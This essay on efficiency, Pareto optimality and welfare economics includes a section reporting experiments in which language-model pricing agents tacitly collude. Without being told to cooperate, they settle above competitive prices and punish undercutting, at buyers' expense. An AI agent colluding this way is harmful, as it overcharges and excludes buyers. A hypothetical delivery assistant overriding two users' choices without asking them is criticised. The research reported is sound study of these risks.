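Huerta de Soto's idea of dynamic efficiency usefully corrects a narrow view of waste, but creativity can serve any goal. A persecutor may invent a faster way to search houses, and a family in hiding may invent a better false wall. Both inventions are creative, but no amount of discovery will coordinate the two plans, because one succeeds only if the other fails. Huerta de Soto can rule out the persecutor's invention because he combines dynamic efficiency with the ethical principle that people are entitled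 to what they create and may not use force to take what others have created. His conclusion depends on that principle, much as Cordato's depends on property rights. Both writers end up close to Rothbard's view that ethics comes first.

### Algorithms that set prices

Buyers and sellers have partly opposed goals. Both gain when a sale takes place, but once the buyer has decided to buy, every extra dollar in the price goes from her to the seller. Competition normally protects buyers, because each seller can win customers by charging a little less than its rivals. If sellers hand their pricing to software, buyers keep that protection only if the software keeps competing.

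*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known early experiment, in which pricing algorithms competed in a simulated market. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action is likely to earn in the long run. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another. If one cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while and then gradually returned to high ones.

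But Q-learning takes a long time to train and competitors can easily exploit it, so it was unclear whether real firms would use it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested language models, which need no special training for the task. Two simulated firms each had their own agent, which set the firm's price in each of 300 rounds. The agents knew their costs, their own sales and profits and both firms' prices over the previous 100 rounds, and could leave themselves notes for the next round. Their instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not suggest cooperating with the other firm. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

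The researchers compared the results with two benchmarks. At the competitive price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price, the firms' combined profit is highest. In 42 runs with GPT-4, the agents generally settled above the competitive price. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5.2 in 21 runs. The table shows the average results over the last 50 rounds of the GPT-5.2 runs.

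| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-5.2 agents | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

Each unit cost 1 to produce, so the average markup rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and the simulated buyers paid the difference. Some stopped buying, since the demand formula implies that each firm sells about 47 units a round at the competitive price but only about 36 at the monopoly price. They lost the benefit they would have gained from the product, and no seller received it.

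Small changes in the instructions affected prices. In the GPT-4 runs, half the pairs of agents were reminded to focus on profit, and the other half were told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both groups set prices above the competitive level, but the pairs reminded about profit set substantially higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price.

To find out why, the researchers went back to early rounds of the GPT-4 runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such changes, the agent then set a price that was higher, on average, by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. This is evidence that fear of a price war helps keep prices up, although losing its other notes could also have affected the agent's price. The market was also simple, and all the runs lasted 300 rounds.

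A further experiment by the same researchers comes closer to purely opposed goals. Two agents repeatedly bid for an item that was worth the same amount to both, and the winner paid its own bid. Since the item was worth the same whoever won it, any money the bidders saved came from the auctioneer. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent earned 11.5 percent of the item's value on average. When they stressed that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6 percent. The auctioneer therefore benefited from instructions that made the agents earn less for the people they bid for.

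### How the setup changes who pays

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that the outcome depends heavily on how a firm sets up its agent. They mainly studied a market in which two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets all the customers. The price in this market affects how buyers and sellers divide the total gain, but not the size of that gain.

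In one setup, each agent received the full price history, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every round. When two such agents competed, buyers kept 15 percent of the total gain across 5 runs. In another setup, each agent received a summary of its own results but not its rival's prices, and every 25 rounds it chose a range of prices and a probability for each. When two of these agents competed, buyers kept 95 percent across 10 runs.

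So the same kind of software, serving a similar goal, can leave buyers with nearly everything or with very little. In follow-up tests, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market where the two products differed. The information an agent received mattered most. Hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the excess in price. Making the agent choose probabilities instead of a single price had little effect.

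In that second market, high prices also drove some buyers away, so the buyers' loss exceeded the sellers' extra profit. Compared with competitive pricing, agents with the full price history reduced the combined gain of buyers and sellers by 12.9 percent, while agents with the summary setup reduced it by 0.8 percent.

Buyers suffer when a pricing agent is good at keeping prices high alongside a rival, but they benefit when it is good at taking the rival's customers. The summary agents also competed against older learning algorithms, which were slow to lower their prices. Over 2,000 rounds, the language models earned 71 to 72 percent of the profits, mostly by undercutting the algorithms. One seller's efficiency was a loss to the other seller, while buyers kept 72 to 84 percent of the total gain.

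When firms use different setups, it is hard to predict which of these outcomes will occur. In one run, an agent that could see its rival's prices kept its own at the maximum, while the other agent matched it or charged slightly less and took 66 percent of the profit. In markets with more than two firms, some prices fell to near the competitive level and others stayed high. The researchers ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they occur. All the experiments used simulated markets, which let the researchers calculate the competitive price exactly but leave out new competitors, angry customers and regulators.

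### Uber and the cost of waiting

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a study of Uber fares and drivers' earnings over time, points out that the ride-hailing company decides both what the passenger pays and what the driver earns. Once a passenger has agreed to a £20 fare, the driver and Uber each want a larger share of it. If the driver's share falls from £15 to £14, Uber gets another pound. They also share some goals, since sending the nearest car saves the driver petrol and makes the passenger more likely to book again.

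Whether such a service is efficient depends on which of the drivers' hours count as an input. According to Binns and colleagues, until a Supreme Court case in 2021, British minimum wage law treated Uber drivers as working only while they were carrying a passenger. The court upheld an employment tribunal's wider view of working time.

Suppose a company's passengers in a small town take 20 trips an hour. Each trip lasts 15 minutes and earns the driver £8. The company could have 10 drivers on the road, or recruit 5 more so that a car is usually closer when somebody books.

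| | 10 drivers | 15 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Trips per hour, all drivers together | 20 | 20 |
| Driver's pay per hour with a passenger | £32 | £32 |
| Driver's pay per hour with the app on | £16 | £10.67 |

With 15 drivers, passengers wait less, and the company collects the same commission on the same number of trips. A manager who counts only the time drivers spend with a passenger in the car will see faster service at no extra cost. But the drivers spend more time waiting unpaid, and each earns a third less per hour on the road.

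## Does Pareto efficiency stay neutral when goals conflict?

Adding the five extra cars makes passengers better off and the first ten drivers worse off, so it is not a Pareto improvement. Approving only changes that leave nobody worse off seems to favor neither passengers nor drivers. But a rule can also favor neither side because it settles very few questions, so we should work out how much this one settles before asking whether it is neutral.

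### When every outcome is efficient

For the farm and the council that wants it to go bankrupt, *F*(*x*) > *F*(*y*) exactly when *T*(*x*) < *T*(*y*), where *F* and *T* are again the two parties' utilities.

If a plan *x* is not Pareto efficient, some other plan *y* makes at least one party better off than *x* does and neither party worse off.

- If *y* made the farm better off, then *F*(*y*) > *F*(*x*), so *T*(*y*) < *T*(*x*) and the council would be worse off.
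- If *y* made the council better off, then *T*(*y*) > *T*(*x*), so *F*(*y*) < *F*(*x*) and the farm would be worse off.

Somebody loses in both cases, so there is no such *y*, and every plan is Pareto efficient.

All four reservoir plans are therefore on the frontier, including S, with its leaking pipes. The test ruled out only S when the town simply wanted water, but it no longer does, because repairing the pipes would go against what the council wants.

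A single pair of parties with strictly opposed goals is enough to make every plan efficient, however many others agree. Suppose ten thousand residents downstream all want the leaks repaired. The farm and the council still belong to the group, and since no two plans give the farm the same score, any switch between plans hurts one of the two. The test rules out S again only if somebody removes the council from the list of parties, and nothing in the test justifies doing that.

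The proof covers only plans that the AI carries out for certain. If the AI may also toss a coin between plans, reversed rankings don't guarantee the result. Suppose the hostile council scores P, Q, S and R at 0, 1, 9 and 10, while the farm scores them at 10, 7, 4 and 2 as before. A coin toss between P and S gives the farm an average of 7, the same as Q, but gives the council an average of 4.5 instead of 1, because the council dislikes Q almost as much as P. If both care only about their average score, the coin toss is a Pareto improvement on Q. If the council's scores are the exact negatives of the farm's, the two averages always add up to zero, so no gamble can help one without hurting the other.

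### How quickly agreement disappears

Few groups contain a perfectly opposed pair. But even without one, agreement becomes rare as the number of parties grows.

Suppose *n* parties each rank two options, A and B. Nobody is indifferent, each is equally likely to prefer either option, and no party's ranking affects another's. The probability that they all prefer A is (1/2)ⁿ, and the probability that they all prefer B is the same. The probability that they agree is therefore

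2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−*n*).

| Parties | Chance that all rank A and B the same way |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/512 |

If A is the current arrangement and B is a proposed reform, the reform is a Pareto improvement only if everyone prefers B, which halves these chances. A reform that affects ten such people would pass about one time in a thousand.

When there are more plans to choose from, the Pareto test rules out many of them for two parties but very few for ten. Suppose the AI has ten plans, ranked from the farm's favourite down. The third plan is Pareto efficient only if the town prefers it to both plans above it, which has a probability of 1/3. The fourth has a probability of 1/4, and so on. The average number of efficient plans is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9, so the test discards about seven of the ten on average. With ten parties, the chance that all of them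 prefer one given plan to another is 1/1,024. Each plan is compared with nine others, so its chance of being eliminated is below 1 percent, and usually all ten plans remain.

Real preferences are not independent coin tosses, and people can agree more or less often than that assumption implies. Almost everybody prefers clean tap water to dirty. If each person has a 99 percent chance of favouring some repair, ten people will all favour it about 90 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for coin tosses. But at the same 99 percent, a hundred people will all favour it only 37 percent of the time, and a thousand people about once in 23,000 times.

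A fixed supply, by contrast, makes agreement less likely. The four reservoir plans form six pairs, and if the farm and the town each ranked the plans at random, they would agree on three pairs on average. They agree on only one, that Q is better than S, even though neither wishes the other harm.

People's feelings about others also affect how often they agree. In the handbook chapter *Efficiency*, Van Staveren points out that people care for others and follow norms of justice, sometimes to their own disadvantage, which should make agreement more common. She also mentions people who enjoy their possessions more when they know that others have less.

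Publicly debated proposals are also an unrepresentative sample. If everybody wants a change, somebody has probably made it already, so the proposals that remain tend to have opponents. How often the Pareto test gives an answer therefore depends on who is choosing and what their options are.

### Choosing a point on the frontier

With the town that wants water, the Pareto test leaves P, Q and R. One way to choose among them is to give each party's utility a weight and add. Let the farm's weight be *w*, a number between 0 and 1, and the town's 1 − *w*. The weighted sums are:

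- P: 10*w*
- Q: 7*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 5 + 2*w*
- R: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*
- S: 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4

Q has a higher sum than R when 5 + 2*w* > 9 − 7*w*, which means *w* > 4/9. P has a higher sum than Q when 10*w* > 5 + 2*w*, which means *w* > 5/8. So R has the highest sum when the farm's weight is below 4/9, Q when it is between 4/9 and 5/8, and P when it is above 5/8.

| Farm's weight | P | Q | R | S | Highest |
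|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 4.0 | R |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | Q |
| 0.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | P |

When both weights are positive, a Pareto improvement always raises the weighted sum, so the plan with the highest sum must be Pareto efficient. This means S never ranks first, but the weights determine which of the efficient plans does.

An operator may choose Q because it looks like a sensible compromise, without thinking about weights. Her choice is still the one that a farm weight between 4/9 and 5/8 would produce, so a mayor who thinks the town deserves a weight of 2/3 has grounds to object.

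Some efficient plans don't correspond to any weights. If Q scored 5 for the farm and 4 for the town, it would still be on the frontier, but P or R would have a higher sum at every weight. Coin tosses remove this exception. An even chance of P or R gives the farm an average of 6 and the town 4.5, so both would prefer it to the weaker Q. (The economist John Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums assumes that gambles like this are available.)

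The plan that equal weights select depends on the scales used to score the plans. On these scores, equal weights select Q. If the town had scored its plans from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 10, they would select R, although the frontier would not change. An operator who chooses equal weights in order to be neutral must therefore first decide how a point on the farm's scale compares with a point on the town's.

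Economists noticed this gap in the 1930s and 1940s. *Mark Blaug on the normativity of welfare economics* (Hands, 2013) explains that even two people trading two goods have infinitely many Pareto-efficient ways to divide them. Under standard assumptions, a perfectly competitive market reaches an efficient allocation, but which one depends on what people owned at the start. The market could reach any of the others if suitable one-off transfers were made beforehand.

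In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed a social welfare function, a formula that gives each state of the world a level of welfare according to some set of ethical values. The weighted sum is a simple example. Paul Samuelson, who developed the idea, wrote that without such a function "it is impossible to decide which of these points is best". He allowed the values to be anyone's, including those of a benevolent despot, a complete egotist or a misanthrope. Bergson thought they should be the values prevailing in the community under study. That is reasonable if the community agrees on its values, but the farm and the town would each propose a different weight.

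An operator could try to avoid weights by starting from the current plan and making only Pareto improvements. If the AI is running S, this rule leads to Q, the only plan that both parties prefer to S. If the AI is running P, the rule keeps P, and the town stays at 0 because of an earlier decision that perhaps nobody tried to justify.

Van Staveren describes Pareto efficiency as a strict version of the do-no-harm principle and argues that it protects the existing distribution. Her objection applies to a rule that allows only Pareto improvements, but not to the frontier, which contains P, Q and R no matter who has the water now. People who defend the status quo as "efficient" often rely on the rule while talking about the frontier.

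### Blaug's three judgements

Choosing among P, Q and R requires values, as Bergson and Samuelson accepted. It is less obvious that ruling out S does. Mark Blaug, a historian of economic thought, argued that values come in here too, and he mocked the "quaint notion" that claims about efficiency are value-free while claims about equity are not. He found three value judgements in the idea of a Pareto-efficient allocation, which Hands discusses:

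1. Each individual is the best judge of his or her own welfare.
2. Social welfare depends only on the welfare of individuals.
3. Nobody may compare one individual's welfare with another's.

The first two already matter when the AI compares S with Q. The AI takes the town's scores from the town, so if the residents have forgotten the last drought and care too little about storing water, it will repeat their mistake. If S keeps a marsh wet, the marsh counts only as far as it matters to somebody on the list. A person who thinks a marsh has value of its own could accept every score in the table and still deny that Q is better.

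The third judgement explains why the test cannot rank P, Q and R against each other. Without comparing the two parties' welfare, nobody can say whether switching from P to Q would benefit the town more than it would harm the farm.

Hands agrees with Blaug about the first two if "efficient" is supposed to mean desirable, but he doubts that the third is an ethical judgement. If welfare is a mental state, a brain scanner might one day measure it, and then whether one person's welfare can be compared with another's would be a factual question. Otherwise, the third looks more like a judgement about the limits of economists' methods.

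Blaug didn't think that finding values in economics ended rational argument, because people's values usually depend on factual beliefs. A resident who defends the leaky pipes because she thinks they feed the marsh may change her mind if a survey shows that a spring feeds it instead.

### The reply that efficiency is only a description

Chris Archibald, an economist at the London School of Economics, took the opposing view. He belonged to a group that wanted to make economics a testable science. In 1959 he argued that an economist can take people's choices as given and ask how different arrangements change what they can choose. He thought this inquiry was factual and that its conclusions "have no prescriptive force".

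Pieter Hennipman defended a similar position against Blaug in 1992. He conceded that economists use efficiency to recommend policies. But an economist can make such a recommendation conditional, as in "if you want a Pareto-efficient allocation, avoid this one." People who reject the goal can still accept the statement, just as they could accept the fire chief's figures.

Hennipman also warned that treating efficiency as an ethical ideal would lead economists to praise it wherever they found it, although "one may very well prefer an inefficient to an efficient Gestapo". His example resembles Rothbard's persecutors, but it mixes means-end efficiency with Pareto efficiency. A secret police that achieves more of its goal with the same staff is more efficient in the means-end sense, but its victims lose, so the change is not a Pareto improvement.

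His point is more troubling when applied to Pareto efficiency, because abolishing the Gestapo would make its commanders worse off and so would not be a Pareto improvement either. A country with a secret police can be Pareto efficient. This supports Hennipman's view that calling an outcome efficient need not mean praising it. But it also supports Blaug's complaint about anyone who does use the word as praise, because they are then giving the persecutors' wishes as much weight as their victims'.

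### Why the two sides talked past each other

Hands thinks nobody can say who won the debate between Blaug and Hennipman, because they were often answering different questions. Economists usually take "normative" to mean "ethical". Philosophers also apply it to other rules about what people ought to do, such as a rule that scientists should test their theories severely. Blaug switched between the two senses without saying so, and Hennipman, who was concerned only with the ethical sense, accused him of evading the subject.

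Archibald and Hennipman also disagreed with Blaug about what welfare economics is. For Archibald and Hennipman, an economist's work is complete once they have shown that an allocation is efficient. Blaug thought of welfare economics as a set of tools for judging policies, so the label "efficient" would hardly belong to it if nobody used the label to judge anything. Both descriptions could be accurate for different economists.

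Hands adds an argument that he thinks Blaug should have made. Archibald and Hennipman compared efficiency to the ordinary theory of consumer choice, which they took to be purely factual. But economists usually assume the preferences in that theory rather than discover them by observation, and they assume preferences that are rational in the sense that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. This requirement is a norm about how to think, though not a moral one.

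The norm becomes a practical problem when a principal is a group. Suppose the town council has three members. The first ranks the plans P, Q, R, the second Q, R, P, and the third R, P, Q. The council prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because P would need a higher score than Q, Q higher than R, and R higher than P. Before anyone can draw a Pareto frontier for the farm and the town, somebody has to decide what the town wants, perhaps by giving the mayor a casting vote.

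### Mongin's intermediate position

Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, rejects both the view that economists should never make value judgments in their work and the view that they make them at every step. For example, an economist can count supermarkets or tons of cement without approving of them.

Mongin mainly disputes a moderate view that he finds common in welfare economics. On this view, economists make a few value judgements, which are easy to spot and to separate from the facts. One of them is that an outcome everyone prefers is better. Mongin replies that economists make many value judgements, that some are hard to spot, and that others cannot be separated from the facts even in principle.

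Mongin reaches this conclusion by asking whether a statement contains an evaluative word and whether the speaker sincerely asserts it. An actor who delivers Hamlet's lines asserts nothing, and an economist who reports that Dan prefers Bordeaux to Burgundy hasn't praised Bordeaux. But some words describe and evaluate at once. Mongin follows the philosopher Bernard Williams in calling them "thick", and his main example from economics is "poverty". Suppose one economist says that people with enough food, basic schooling and health care are not poor, while another says that they are poor if they can afford nothing more. Even if the two agree about every family's budget, they can't settle whether these families are poor without discussing how bad it is to live that way.

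In conversation, whether someone calls a plan "inefficient" often depends on their goals. An engineer calls plan S inefficient because it loses water, and a birdwatcher disagrees because the lost water feeds the marsh, although both accept the same meter readings. "Pareto efficient" has a stricter definition, so the two will agree on whether a plan meets it once somebody has fixed the parties, the plans and the scores.

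Mongin grants that such a translation is possible but thinks it makes Archibald's version uninteresting. In that version, "everyone is better off under X than under Y" means only that everyone would choose X over Y. The theorem that competitive markets are efficient then becomes a claim about what people would choose, and is at best a roundabout test of whether a market is competitive. Economists care about the theorem because they think efficiency, or the freedom to trade, is worth having.

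This shows more about why people study efficiency than about what the word must mean. Even someone who wishes both the farm and the water-hungry town ill can use the fact that they prefer Q to S, since it tells him which repair to sabotage. Archibald and Hennipman are right that such a fact can be neutral. But the AI at the reservoir acts, by opening and closing valves. If its instructions are to replace any plan that is not Pareto efficient, it acts on Blaug's first two judgements even if nobody has stated them, and the person who wrote the instructions has to defend those judgements.

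### Sen's two readers

If everyone affected prefers one outcome to another, few people would want to choose the less preferred one. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that even this principle can conflict with a modest belief in individual liberty, namely that at least two people should each have the final say over one personal matter, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly.

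Amartya Sen's example has two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude thinks the book is indecent. If somebody must read it, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would prefer that Prude had to read it.

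Now suppose that a planner wants to respect both liberty and unanimity.

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so "nobody reads it" is better than "Prude reads it".
2. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the first is better than the second.

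Each outcome is now worse than one of the others, so the planner can't choose any of them without breaking a rule. Sen's theorem generalises this by showing that no method of choosing can respect unanimous preferences, give two people a protected choice each, and work for every possible combination of preferences.

The paradox arises because each man has preferences about what the other reads. The economist Julian Blau called such preferences "nosy" and proved that the paradox cannot arise without them. If Lewd cared only about his own reading, he would not prefer that Prude take the book, and the third step would fail. One response is therefore to ignore nosy preferences, but someone then has to decide which ones are nosy. The views of the farm's neighbours on its pesticides may be partly about their own lungs and partly about how other people ought to farm.

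The two men also agree for very different reasons. Prude wants to protect Lewd from the book, and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. Sen (1996), in *Rights*, observed that reflecting on the paradox can change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". Their identical rankings may be weak evidence that they have a common interest.

Economists and philosophers have disagreed about how much the result matters. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) argues that such conflicts will be unlikely, and the losses small, if the people who write a constitution choose well which actions to protect. That seems plausible for sleeping positions, since hardly anybody would give up their own comfort to control how a stranger sleeps. It seems less plausible for religion or sex, where people have made large sacrifices to control one another.

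Changing the definition of freedom doesn't easily remove the problem either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* finds a version of the paradox in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. The philosopher Hun Chung proved that the conflict can persist even when people are allowed to describe the same events in different ways, according to the science blog Mapping Ignorance.

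Other critics think Sen misdescribed what a right is. According to *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), his formulation often conflicts with our intuitive view of rights, and it is better to treat rights as part of the rules of a game. On this approach, Prude's right allows him to put the book down without obliging society to rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". This fits ordinary speech better, but Prude can still decline the book and Lewd read it, even though both would have preferred Prude to read it.

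### Could Prude and Lewd make a deal?

The most common reply is that Prude and Lewd can sign a contract. Prude promises to read the book, and Lewd promises not to. Both prefer this to what happens if each exercises his right, so both have a reason to sign. Nobody has violated anyone's liberty, because a person who has a right can usually agree not to use it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard worked out a version of liberal rights along these lines that is consistent with the Pareto principle.

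The reply works well in one of Gibbard's own examples. Alice wants to paint her house blue, and her neighbour Bob wants to paint his green. They detest each other so much that each would accept a house in a colour they hate, red for Alice and yellow for Bob, if the other had to do the same. Left alone, they paint their houses blue and green, but under a contract they paint them red and yellow, and each is happier because the other is miserable. Each can check from the pavement that the other has kept the bargain.

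Prude and Lewd would find this harder. Prude would rather not read the book at all, so he has a reason to turn the pages without looking. Lewd still wants to read it and can buy another copy. Crooted Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) includes the objection that a contract means something only if the state enforces it. If Lewd reads the book after all, the state must fine him, and imprison him if he refuses to pay. Punishing a man for reading a novel at home is hard to reconcile with liberty, even if he once agreed not to read it.

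Liberal states already refuse to enforce some voluntary contracts, such as those in which people sell themselves into slavery. *Coercion contract and the limits of the market* (2007) looks for general rules for overriding free contract that stay within the Paretian framework and don't depend on a belief in rights. It points out that the principle of free contract already depends on an idea of what counts as voluntary. If Prude signs because Lewd has threatened to read the book aloud under his window, his signature is little evidence that he agreed voluntarily.

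A deal also becomes harder to reach as more people are involved. Two men can negotiate over one book in an afternoon, but if a million readers and a million disapproving neighbours must all consent, a few of them can hold out for better terms. Negotiating may then take more time and money than the deal is worth to the parties.

*Liberal Rights in a Pareto-optimal Code* offers a different solution, based on John Stuart Mill. Society applies the Pareto principle when it chooses its code of rights, and people then make whatever choices the code allows. A planner following this approach doesn't override Lewd's right to read just because both men would prefer another outcome in this case. But the approach gives up the idea that unanimous preference should always decide the outcome, and people with opposed goals may also disagree about the code.

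Knowing that two people would agree is also different from having their agreement. Suppose Prude and Lewd share a house and an AI assistant that manages their deliveries. The assistant knows both rankings, so it can tell that both men prefer Prude to have the book. If it sends him the book and blocks Lewd's order, it produces the same result as the contract, but neither man has given up his right to choose. Either man could reasonably complain that he would have liked to be asked.

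## Can gains and losses be added into one efficiency score?

The assistant that sends Prude the book at least picks an outcome that both men prefer. Governments rarely have such an option. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, the British economist John Hicks (1939) explained that almost any reform changes some price, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. Cheaper bread, for example, helps people who eat it and hurts people who sell grain.

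Instead of waiting for a Pareto improvement, a government could add up everybody's gains, subtract everybody's losses and go ahead if the total is positive. Hicks compared this to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. An economist can combine the readings only by deciding how much weight to give each one, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal ones.

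### The Kaldor–Hicks test

Hicks thought that his colleague Nicholas Kaldor had found a way to avoid this problem. Kaldor's example was the Corn Laws, which taxed grain imported into Britain until Parliament repealed them in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod had argued in 1938 that the public's gain exceeded the landowners' loss only if one treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied the next year that economists didn't need to compare people's happiness. Feldman, in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, quotes him as saying that they need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating the losers. Kaldor thought that whether to actually compensate the landowners was a political question.

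This became the Kaldor–Hicks test: a change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they pay. Suppose repeal is worth £10 million a year to people who buy bread and costs landowners £6 million. The buyers could hand over £6 million and still be £4 million ahead, so repeal passes. If *gᵢ* is the most that person *i* would pay for the change, or minus the least that *i* would accept to put up with it, the test in money is

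*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ* > 0.

Repeal combined with payment from the buyers is a Pareto improvement. Without the payment, the landowners are £6 million poorer, even though the buyers could have afforded to compensate them. Hicks conceded that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" and advised economists to consider each reform together with some way of compensating the losers.

He also warned that compensation can reduce production. Suppose taxing bread buyers to pay the landowners would waste £5 million in collection costs and lost output. Only £5 million of the buyers' gain would remain, which is less than the landowners lost. If an economist ignores this cost, repeal passes the test even though the buyers could not fully compensate the landowners.

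The test is the usual basis of cost-benefit analysis, in which officials put a money value on each effect of a project and compare the totals. In *The Ideology of Efficiency*, Bromley (1990) traces the American practice to a Flood Control Act of the 1930s, which allowed public works on rivers and harbours if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the costs. Early in the Reagan era, the White House called for a similar analysis of all government regulations. The method looks impartial because a dollar counts the same whether it goes to a farmer or a shipping company.

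### A change that passes in both directions

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the test. Suppose Ann has two apples and Ben has one pear. A change would leave Ann with one apple and Ben with two pears. Both would rather have one of each fruit than two of the same.

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 apples | 1 pear |
| After | 1 apple | 2 pears |
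| After, if Ben gave Ann a pear | 1 apple, 1 pear | 1 pear |
| Before, if Ann gave Ben an apple | 1 apple | 1 apple, 1 pear |

The change hurts Ann and helps Ben, but it passes because Ben could give her one of his pears. Ann would then have one of each fruit, which she likes better than two apples, and Ben would have the pear he started with. If they can cut the fruit, Ben could keep a slice of Ann's pear, and both would gain.

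Suppose the change has happened and somebody proposes to reverse it. Ann would regain her second apple and Ben would lose his second pear. Ann could then give Ben an apple. She would have one apple, as she did before the reversal, and he would have one apple and one pear instead of two pears. The reversal therefore passes too, so an official who followed the test could approve the change and then approve its repeal.

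This happens because the test compares one actual outcome with every way people could share the goods in the other. Ann and Ben are better off with one apple and two pears shared well than with two apples and one pear shared badly, and this still holds if the two bundles are swapped.

Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Under this double test, neither of Ann and Ben's outcomes counts as better than the other. According to Feldman, the economist Paul Samuelson objected that the double test can approve one way of sharing out a new stock of goods but not another way of sharing the same stock. Samuelson thought that for every possible way of sharing the old stock, the new stock should have to offer a better one, which is a much harder standard to meet.

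Platts (1978) reported in *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that analysts paid attention to reversals in theory but seldom when they evaluated a policy. Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the analysts were right. They discuss an example with the same numbers as Ann and Ben's, which the legal philosopher Jules Coleman had used to attack the test. They point out that if the same land can grow either fruit, better outcomes than the original two are possible. A planner could grow one apple and two pears and give Ann one of each, or grow two apples and one pear and give Ben one of each. Neither of these better outcomes passes the test against the other, so the contradiction disappears.

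They also prove that if the range of goods a society can produce stays the same, a reversal requires an inferior good, which people want less of as they get richer. If the range changes, a reversal requires that the society can now produce more of some things but less of others. New technology usually doesn't have that effect, though a dam may well bring more electricity and fewer salmon. Just and colleagues answer that governments can usually adjust the size of a project instead of choosing between two fixed options.

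I find this fairly convincing about how often reversals happen.

In Ann and Ben's case, though, a planner who avoids the contradiction still has to decide which of them gets the extra fruit. The test doesn't settle that choice, and Just and colleagues accept that no objective criterion can rank distributions of income.

Adding up money values can produce reversals even where the original test doesn't. Feldman describes a 1974 example by the economist Robin Boadway in which goods change owners but their total quantities stay the same. The gainers' money gains exceed the losers' money losses when the goods change hands, and again when they change back. The calculation values each person's gain at the prices that follow the move, as if those prices would hold however much anyone bought or sold. But if the gainers actually paid the losers, people would buy different things and prices would shift.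 The problem disappears if relative prices stay constant, which is a reasonable assumption for a footbridge but not for a national farming reform.

### Money as the common measure

In his Econlib entry, Heyne defends money because prices let many people compare their valuations. For example, the owner of the lot at Fifth and Main can take the highest bid even if everyone in town would like a slightly different building there. Heyne contrasts this with commuting by car, where drivers pay nothing for the city's air or streets. Nobody can easily find out whether Jack values clean air more than Jill values a fast journey, so the city gets smog and traffic jams that no one wanted.

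Heyne also considers critics' example of a wealthy dowager who outbids the mother of an undernourished baby for scarce milk to wash her diamonds in. If the dowager would pay $20 for a bottle and the mother can find only $2, giving it to the dowager produces $18 more in monetary value. Heyne calls the example strained, because an economy that pursues efficiency almost always gets milk to both of them. He grants that efficiency isn't the highest good, but thinks that our easy judgement about a baby and some diamonds can't settle the countless ordinary decisions that bring milk to people who live far from dairy farms.

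This is a good argument for letting prices guide milk production, but a weaker one for using them to measure how much good a bottle does. High bids encourage farmers to keep more cows, but when an official has one bottle and two claimants, their bids depend mostly on who has money.

Richard Posner, an American legal scholar and later a federal judge, made the money total a principle for courts. From the 1970s he argued that the common law tends to maximise wealth and that this is an attractive aim. He defined wealth as the dollar value people place on what they have, rather than the quantity of money. The value of a thing is what its owner would accept for it or what somebody else would pay.

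Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, asked whether a society with more wealth in this sense is better in any way. In his example, Derek is poor and ill and owns a book that comforts him, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he will read it some day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without payment, at less expense than haggling would have involved. The book now belongs to someone who values it at $3 instead of $2, so wealth has risen by a dollar. Dworkin denied that this made society better even in a small way that the unfairness outweighed.

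If Amartya had bought the book for $2.50, wealth would have risen by the same dollar, but each man would have gained 50 cents and few people would object. So the total gain in wealth can't explain why the sale seems better than the seizure.
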